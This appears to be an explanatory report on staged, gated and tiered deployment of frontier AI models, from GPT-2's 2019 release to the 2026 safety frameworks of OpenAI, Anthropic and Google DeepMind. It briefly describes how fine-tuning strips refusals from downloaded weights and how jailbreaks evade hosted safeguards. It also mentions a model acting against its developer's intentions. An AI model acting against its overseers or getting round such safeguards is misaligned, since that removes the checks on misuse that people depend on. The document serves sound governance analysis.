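# Staged and granular deployment of increasingly capable AI models

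## What it means to divide up access to an AI model

Staged and granular deployment are ways of releasing an artificial intelligence model by degrees, instead of giving everyone the same model on the same day. The developer decides who gets the model first, what those people may do with it, and which protections come with it. These choices arise mostly for frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available at the time, such as the strongest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

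For some years after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, developers opened new models to the public at launch. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026), an article on a Spanish technology site, describes the old routine as an announcement, a chatbot, an API (explained below) and open access for anyone. In 2026 the largest developers began to offer their most capable models to trusted customers first, and to everyone else later or perhaps never. One reason is that such models are dual use, meaning they are useful for both protection and attack. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can help the bank repair them or help a thief get in, and the bank and the thief may type much the same request.

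In this report, "release" means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. "Deployment" means putting a model to use, including inside the company, so a model that only its developer's engineers use is deployed but unreleased.

### Serving a model and publishing its weights

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model, so the developer's choice of who gets the file matters a great deal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company can keep the weights private, give some users limited access, or let anyone download them.

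Most frontier developers keep the model file on their own servers. A customer sends a request over the internet, and the servers run the model and return the answer. The customer can type the request into a website or send it from their own program through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software use another. Either way, the customer never has a copy of the model.

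Since every request passes through the developer's computers, the developer keeps control after release. It can scan requests for abuse, cap the number each customer can send, improve the filters for all customers at once, cut off a single account, or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list these among the controls that a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. Withdrawal can be quick. In June 2026, Anthropic responded to a US government order by announcing, the same day, that it was removing two models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

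None of these controls works on a downloaded copy. Anyone who has the copy can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) and remove the refusals that the developer trained in. They can also share it, and the developer cannot take it back. Most models released this way are only open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights but withholds the training code and data, though people often call them "open source".

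The difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights is sharp but not total. Hosting does not stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The developer also doesn't always know who is using a hosted model, because customers share passwords, and when a customer builds an app on the API, the developer knows the app's maker but not its users. A model that is free to download, meanwhile, can be expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running even a compressed version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end chips, costing about $200,000 before servers. The paper therefore distinguishes availability from accessibility, which it judges by the resources a model needs, how easy it is to operate, and how useful it is for the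 task. By that measure, a hosted chatbot with a good interface may give an unskilled user, well-meaning or not, more capability than downloadable weights do.

### From fully closed to fully open

Developers can choose among several levels of access between keeping a model secret and publishing it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts access into six levels, using systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

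| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use the parts or versions released so far | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Send requests through the developer's own website or app | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own programs, and sometimes fine-tune the model on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
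| Downloadable | Copy the weights and run them | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Copy the weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, by the BigScience research community |

Further down the table, outside researchers can examine a system more thoroughly, and its developer has less control over what people do with it. Solaiman also found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. This pattern could reflect caution, or the fact that the companies able to build the largest models also have a business to protect, and the data do not separate the two explanations.

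The staged level fits the scale awkwardly because the other five describe what outsiders can do at a given moment, whereas a staged release moves from one position to another. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards. Someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, so the company lost control of the timing. Solaiman treats gating, or selecting who may have access, as a separate choice that a developer can add to a hosted model, an API or a download. Gating is least reliable for downloads, because an approved researcher can send the file to a colleague.

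*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that developers should keep a model hosted when it could do harm. Structured access means a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, meant to prevent the user from using the system harmfully, on purpose or by accident, and from altering or rebuilding it to get around that restriction. Developers can build controls on use into the software, for example by training a model to refuse certain requests, or into the procedures around it. A company that did not want its model to diagnose illness could delete medical text from the training data, or it could vet its customers and turn away those who wanted the model for diagnosis. Controls on modification protect the controls on use, since a user who can retrain the model can remove whatever the developer built into it.

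The argument rests on a model being both information and a tool. Shevlane compares hosted access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building without giving the holder the building's plans. Information is much harder to divide in this way. When researchers at Microsoft worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, they published the model without the code that makes it produce text. Users could generate nothing without that code, but those who found a substitute online had the full model. Partial disclosure could not have limited users to the harmless uses.

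One objection to structured access is that it leaves the decisions with a few companies that have a commercial interest in them. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also argues that open publication spreads power less than it seems to, because it gives each person the freedom to use the technology but no say over how others use it. He is right about publication, but the objection still holds wherever no outside body has set rules.

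### Four ways to release one model

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron, which writes software and is unusually good at finding security flaws. The company will serve Heron from its own computers, and could do so in any of the following ways.

- Staged release is release in steps, so that what the developer learns at one step can change the next. The company offers everyone a smaller, weaker Heron in January and watches what people do with it. Some use it to write fraudulent emails, so the company builds a filter, and it releases the full Heron in April, two months later than it had hoped.
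- A phased rollout is a staged release in which the same model reaches successive groups of users. Full-strength Heron goes to 500 customers in January, to 50,000 in February if nothing alarming has turned up, and to everyone in April.
- Gated access is access only for people or organisations that the developer has approved. Hospitals and software makers apply, the company checks them, and those that pass get Heron. The company may never widen the circle.
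- Tiered availability means that different groups or uses get different models, functions or safeguards at the same time. On a single day in January the public gets Heron with its security skills blocked, vetted security firms get it unblocked, and school accounts get a smaller model. Nobody is waiting for a next step.

A release is staged if evidence gathered early on could change what happens later. A company that sets every date in advance and keeps to them whatever happens is only following a timetable. Access is gated if it requires approval, and tiered if different customers have different access at the same time.

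Real releases mix these methods, for example by using gated access as the first step of a phased rollout. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026 with access only for vetted cybersecurity experts, and planned to collect testers' feedback before making it widely available (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

Usage is also looser than these definitions. *Staged release*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that the term once meant releasing a less powerful version first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. For models behind an API, it can now mean releasing a weaker version first, giving access to a few users first, or initially switching off some functions. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, lists limiting an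 API to vetted users, expanding access gradually, and initially holding back the weights as examples of "staging the access". A specialist interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) instead had in mind moving up Solaiman's scale, from research papers to an API to the weights.

### The lines along which a developer can divide access

In practice, the main ways to divide access to an AI model are by time, user, type of use, product features, location and strength of safeguards. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on how developers should respond when a released model causes problems, lists many of the tools for doing this.

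Dividing access by user requires a list of people to block or to allow, and a way to identify them. OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification* explains that some models and features require a check on the business, an individual's identity, or both. A business may have to supply its registration documents, and an individual may have to supply a physical government ID and perhaps a selfie. Passing the check for one product does not necessarily give access to another.

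Dividing access by use means allowing customers to use a model for some purposes but not others, even though it could serve them all. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, which it began offering through an API in 2020. It treated extracting keywords from text as generally safe, banned spam, and judged uses involving social media posts case by case. Such rules work only if someone monitors what customers do, because a form doesn't reveal whether a customer has described their purpose honestly.

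Product features are the functions around the model. A developer can withhold fine-tuning or tools such as web browsing, limit how much text the model handles at once, or limit how many steps it takes without human involvement. A developer can also limit the volume of use. OpenAI caps requests per minute and per day, partly to prevent misuse and partly to share out its computing capacity, and raises the caps automatically as a customer spends more. A high limit therefore mostly reflects how much a customer has spent, and OpenAI's documentation treats it separately from permission to use a given model.

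Dividing access by place is harder than it looks. A developer can restrict a group's access only if it can tell which customers belong to that group. The order that Anthropic received in June 2026 covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, so it divided people by nationality rather than location. Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone.

Finally, customers can get the same model with weaker or stronger safeguards, which are measures that limit what a released model will do or for whom. These include trained refusals, account checks and classifiers (separate programs that flag or block risky requests or answers). Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, as Xataka notes, but Fable has extra safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

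Deployment is granular when the developer divides access along several of these lines at once instead of making a single yes-or-no decision. *Deployment Corrections* gives the example of a company that lets approved outside auditors fine-tune a model and use it in full, while other customers can do neither. The paper also describes a hypothetical developer that raises the number of requests allowed per hour, then finds people running harmful automated agents on the model. The developer restores the old cap for everyone except customers approved in advance, such as emergency services. This restricts access by volume, user and use, and most customers get slower service instead of losing access.

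### Ordinary rollouts and the question for the cases

Other kinds of software are also released in steps. A company updating a banking app may send the new version to one phone in a hundred, look for crashes, and widen the group as it fixes them. The purpose is mainly to catch faults, so almost any sample of users will do. When a model has a dangerous ability, it matters much more who is in the sample. One per cent of a hundred million users is a million people, which is enough to expose most bugs but also to include some criminals. There also isn't always a fault to fix, because a model that finds security holes is working as designed.

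AI developers also stagger launches for reasons other than safety, such as a shortage of computing capacity. Xataka suggests a commercial motive too, since restricting access to a model makes it harder for rivals to copy. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer held back a launch out of caution or for business reasons.

Toh and Jain argue that access to a system should become narrower and more conditional as the system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more able to do harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, also recommends tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed. Many developers have already made similar commitments by setting capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or limits on release. But narrower access is not necessarily finer-grained. If only ten firms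 may use a model, all on identical terms, access is narrow but not granular. Access can also be granular without being narrow, for example if everybody may use a model but under five different sets of terms. The releases from GPT-2 onwards test the claim that release should become more fine-grained as capability rises.

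## GPT-2, 2019: one model family released in four sizes

The term "staged release" comes from OpenAI's release of GPT-2. The model wrote about a page of plausible English, sometimes with errors such as fires burning under water, and any current chatbot is far more capable. OpenAI has long since stopped releasing its flagship models this way, but it published an unusually full account of what it did between the stages, and it traces its current release policy back to them.

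### The four releases

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and found that the model could continue almost any opening with coherent paragraphs. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or numerical weights.

OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam.

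OpenAI called this an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It gave no schedule for releasing the rest. It first described its approach as "staged release" in May, saying the aim was to give people time to assess the models, discuss their effects on society and evaluate each stage.

In its May update, OpenAI released the second model, which has 355 million parameters. (OpenAI's early posts give 117 and 345 million for the first two sizes because it had miscounted.) OpenAI judged the new model riskier than the first but much less risky than the largest, and thought many other groups could already train something similar. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners who worked on AI and security.

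OpenAI released the third model, with 774 million parameters, on 20 August (LLM Reference, *New AI Models*, 2019). OpenAI reported at the time that other laboratories had shown they could coordinate on release, but that people found the model's text convincing and that the text was hard to detect with software. OpenAI said the results on convincing text made it more cautious. It went ahead because it had seen little misuse and many helpful applications, such as code completion tools, and because of what it had learned from its partners. It planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the third model changed its mind.

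OpenAI published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported that day. OpenAI said its main reason was to help researchers detect GPT-2's output. It also thought the full model was only slightly more convincing than the third model. Others had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI completed its plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

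### What OpenAI did between the steps

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), a report by OpenAI staff and outside partners, is the fullest record of the nine months. Alongside the public release, OpenAI gave four institutions gated access to the unreleased models: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies that studies terrorism.

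Under the agreements, a partner could use the model only for approved research, had to report every four weeks, and had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. Only the partner's liability was unlimited. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and the team suggested that future schemes vet a researcher once and then grant access to several models.

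Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain surveyed people to find out whether they believed news stories written by GPT-2. For the first survey, the team had each model continue a real *New York Times* article 20 times and picked the three or four most readable results. Readers judged stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two larger models scored around 75%, statistically similar to real *Times* articles.

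The second survey used stories that were not hand-picked, because hand-picking hides how bad the typical output is. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. A program then removed stray text such as advertisements. Two hundred people per model each read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Some readers suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine had produced it. Many who noticed errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

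OpenAI relied on the small gap between the last two scores when it released the full model. The gap was not statistically significant, but Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more respondents. The full model's advantage was mostly in its best stories, and a propagandist can choose which stories to use. Even there the difference was small, with 19 of 200 readers giving the full model top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the smaller model. All the stories were about one news event, so the survey provides little evidence about spam or impersonation.

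The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. It then had each version complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world, and analysed the vocabulary and topics of about 50 outputs per version. The text mostly matched the ideology of its source, though the models occasionally produced arguments for the other side. This showed that using GPT-2 to generate extremist propaganda was feasible, but not that any extremist group was trying it or would gain much from it.

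OpenAI first built a simple detector of machine-written text based on word frequencies and tested it on an even mix of human and machine text, where guessing would be right half the time. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. A better detector, built on a language model named RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the full model's text. OpenAI thought a system in real use would need 99.9% or more because of the volume of text it would check. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

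The detection work also revealed a weakness in staging by size. Detectors trained on text from a small model did worse on text from a larger one, while those trained on a large model's text also worked well on text from smaller models. A defender who had seen only the early releases was therefore poorly prepared for the later ones. OpenAI partly addressed this in May by publishing sample text from all four sizes, including the two it was still withholding.

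OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. OpenAI attributed the talk to press coverage of the launch, and it had declined by mid-May. The monitoring could detect amateurs but, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, it could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals. They also mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

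### The criticism and OpenAI's answers

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Wikipedia's *GPT-2* quotes one critic who compared the model to Photoshop, which did little damage to society because everyone knows photographs can be faked. If that is right, releasing a model widely is itself a way to protect people. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company on the grounds that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. OpenAI agreed that the public needed to become more sceptical, but wanted to give people time to do so before it released the strongest version.

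Press coverage probably made the dispute worse. In its headline, The Next Web referred back to a generator that was "too dangerous to release", whereas OpenAI had expressed concerns and acknowledged its own uncertainty.

Another complaint was that secrecy hurt people building defences. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and found that it was also the best detector of its own output. They concluded that developers should release such models. OpenAI replied that release also helps attackers. Its experiments also undercut part of the argument, because RoBERTa, which isn't designed to write text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of similar size. Building a detector mainly required samples of the model's writing, which OpenAI could publish without the weights. That also weakens OpenAI's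 main reason for publishing the weights in November, though researchers who had them could study fine-tuned versions too.

OpenAI had a weaker answer to concerns about fairness. Four institutions could study the large models, while researchers who couldn't afford to train their own had to wait. Solaiman and colleagues accept that private sharing should not disadvantage these researchers too much, but they propose no way to prevent it.

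Critics also pointed out that others could build the model themselves. OpenAI had conceded this in February, and claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many groups did so at first and allow time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two researchers at Brown University published theirs, OpenGPT-2, in August, partly to show that it could be done. The chipmaker Nvidia had also trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the model OpenAI was withholding.

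So the delay had lasted roughly six months when a comparable model became public. It also seems to have influenced other developers, since the Allen Institute and AI21 Labs both held back their larger models that year. By November, withholding the largest model offered little protection, and releasing it served mainly to complete the experiment.

Some observers saw a commercial motive for the staged release. Tech Brew (2025) dates OpenAI's retreat from openness to GPT-2, and notes that in the same period the company changed from a nonprofit to a partly for-profit business and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft. The timing suggests a commercial motive, but OpenAI published the full weights nine months after first withholding them, which a company protecting a product would probably not have done.

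### Which fears held up

The wave of machine-written disinformation and spam that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not appear in 2019, as far as anyone could tell. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), writes that the concern was "obviously in retrospect" misplaced. The evidence suggests that GPT-2 did little harm, but it can't show whether the staged release helped, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warns against dismissing the decision as silly without understanding exactly why it was a mistake.

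The more general fears proved more accurate. Readers did find the text credible, and detecting it was as hard as OpenAI said. Hostile groups also began using language models once the models became more useful. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to shut out state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI could do so because it hosted those models. After two years of running its API, OpenAI also reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most.

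### From model sizes to groups of users

Because OpenAI was publishing GPT-2's weights, size was almost the only thing it could vary for the public. GPT-3, in 2020, was much more capable, and OpenAI kept its weights private. In June it began giving developers and researchers access through an API and planned to admit more people over time, so the stages were now groups of users instead of model sizes. OpenAI said it chose this approach because selling access would help pay for its research, and because it felt "inherently safer" to release a model whose access it could adjust if harmful uses emerged.

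The policy that OpenAI calls iterative deployment grew out of this. It means releasing steadily more capable AI, learning from how people use it, and giving society time to adjust. It resembles staged release, but each step is usually a new model rather than a stage in the release of one model. A company can therefore follow the policy while opening each new model to everyone on the first day, as long as no model is too large a jump from the last.

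OpenAI has given conflicting accounts of how iterative deployment began. Its 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes the handling of GPT-2 to an older outlook, in which the company expected powerful AI to arrive in one sudden leap and so treated weak systems with "outsized caution". It links iterative deployment to the newer view that progress is continuous. Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 report and later OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history, arguing that GPT-2's release had foreshadowed iterative deployment. He also thought the new account tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The 2019 documents support Brundage on the history, since OpenAI's stated purpose for staged release already included evaluating the effects of each stage. Altman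 now also credits the GPT-2 episode with leading OpenAI to the strategy.

Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) states the current policy, that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability". He adds that this takes time, that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company may sometimes have to give users less freedom in exchange for more resilience. The 2025 statement had already said that OpenAI might limit a model to trusted users or release only tools the model had produced.

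The policy now also covers use inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how staff had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before reaching outside customers.

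## Company rules and laws that tie release to capability

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it had no written rule about which findings would stop the next stage. Since 2023, the largest developers have published such rules, which require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed such policies, and Anthropic published its own in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies that also set conditions for halting development.

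### How a threshold works: the case of biology

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure it, and people could not do the same damage with older tools. Three areas qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

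OpenAI defines two levels of capability. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives novices (anyone with basic relevant technical training) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making one without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

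Fixing the comparison at 2021 stops the threshold from drifting. If OpenAI compared each model with the best one already on the market, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model appearing to add much.

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets a score for each in advance that suggests the model may have reached the capability level. The biology tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what it can do. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or attempts by human experts.

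The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which weighs all the evidence and decides whether the model has reached the level. If it has, the group examines a second report on how someone could use the model to cause the harm, the safeguards against this, and how well they performed in testing. The group can recommend release, more testing, or release on different terms. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

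If OpenAI rates a model High in biology, it must protect the model against theft and must have strong safeguards against misuse before any outside customer gets it, but employees can use it in the meantime. A Critical rating also restricts development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so its rule was to halt further development until it had specified them. It said it had no Critical model and expected to revise the framework before it had one. OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026, to GPT-6 Astra, for cybersecurity.

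The difference follows from the source of the danger. OpenAI expects a High biology model to do harm mainly through its users, so controlling who can use it and how addresses most of the risk. A Critical model could also do severe harm through a malicious employee or by acting against its developer's intentions, and keeping it from customers would not prevent either.

### Three companies' frameworks

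Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for any model that reaches a "Critical Capability Level". An internal body must approve the safety case before external release. In April 2026 the company added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but less severe risks, with proportionately lighter requirements.

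Anthropic used to have the most automatic rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the next capability threshold or the required safeguards were in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

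The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and controls against theft of the weights. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

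| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main biology threshold | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining, and using, catastrophic weapons | Enough help to people with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| What crossing it triggers | Safeguards before outside release | Planned protections, with no automatic bar on release | A safety case and internal approval before outside release |
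| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal "governance function" |
| How rivals count | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without comparable ones | Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, or if its rivals are more careful than it is | Weak safeguards on rival models count towards judging a release acceptable |

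The thresholds don't specify which customers should get a model. That question arises when a company chooses its safeguards, and all three frameworks allow different access for different customers. OpenAI accepts "trust-based access" as a safeguard, meaning evidence that the people who get the model will not use it to cause the harm in question. It also requires a new assessment if a change in the terms of release, such as publishing the weights, makes the old one inapplicable.

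Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. Since October 2024 it has allowed safeguards to differ between groups of users. It requires intensive attempts to break the safeguards of a generally available model, but only access controls and monitoring for sufficiently trusted users. Google DeepMind treats the size of a release as a separate factor, because a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one. It may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers.

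A company can therefore release a model that crosses a capability threshold by limiting its customers or uses. But none of the three companies has to set these limits. A company confident in its classifiers could follow its own rules and release the same model to everyone.

### Who judges, and on what evidence

In each framework, the company decides whether its own model has reached a capability threshold, and it also bears the commercial cost of a delay. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend against a release, but the company's leadership can overrule it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

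The companies reply that they are letting outsiders examine their judgements. Anthropic must commission an outside review if a model crosses the company's most serious threshold and the public version of its risk report leaves out important information. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they see a nearly complete version of the report. OpenAI works with outside testers when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Outside reviewers can embarrass a company, but none of these policies lets them stop a release.

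A test can show that a model has an ability, but a poor result may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to draw the ability out. Better supporting software can also make an old model more capable after release. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. Because of this caution, a High rating does not always reflect a demonstrated danger.

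METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to distinguish it from a stronger model. Anthropic's evidence that the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers included a survey of its own staff. METR noted that one respondent had never directly answered the relevant question.

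### Rules that move

Companies can also rewrite a rule before it applies to them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had triggered the third level although Anthropic had not defined the fourth as promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy described the abilities that would call for the fourth level. The 2023 promise had also covered tests to give early warning of those abilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels. It disclosed the change in the policy's changelog under March 2025, only two months before Opus 4 triggered the third level.

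Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends vague early commitments as a kind of minimum viable product that a company can try, find fault with and improve. He argues that waiting for rigorous risk management could take decades, and that critics should look at how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions. Anthropic does well on frequency, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. But the number of versions doesn't show whether each revision improved or weakened the policy, and the February 2026 revision did both. It removed a promise to pause and added regular risk reports and outside review.

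thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the new policy is a plan of action whose central principle is trust, and that nothing in it is a commitment. This goes slightly too far. Anthropic does promise to delay development and deployment if it has a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It makes a similar promise if all its competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. But Anthropic judges whether these conditions hold, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure.

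### If a rival releases first

OpenAI's framework has a clause on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

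The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards accomplish less once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. If criminals can use an unprotected model, a strict filter on ChatGPT may only send them to that model while inconveniencing researchers. The objection is that the least careful developer then sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI included the last condition, that its safeguards stay stricter than the other developer's, to avoid such a race to the bottom. It would stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. It offers little protection against a rival with no safeguards at all, since almost any filter would be stricter. The decision to loosen safeguards would then depend on OpenAI's own judgement that the overall risk would not increase.

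Google DeepMind considers rival models in its ordinary assessment, so it needs no special clause for them. It considers the risk added by its own release likely to be low if a similarly capable public model has few protections, and it does not require its safeguards to be stricter than the rival's. Anthropic allows the same kind of argument, but if the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company.

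### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been the hardest to apply. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is probably part of the reason.

"Dramatically" means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.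 In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

In August Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version, but that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nonetheless leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. In November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it seemed to have been crossed already. Cotra is a METR researcher, but she did not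 work on its assessment and was giving her own view.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

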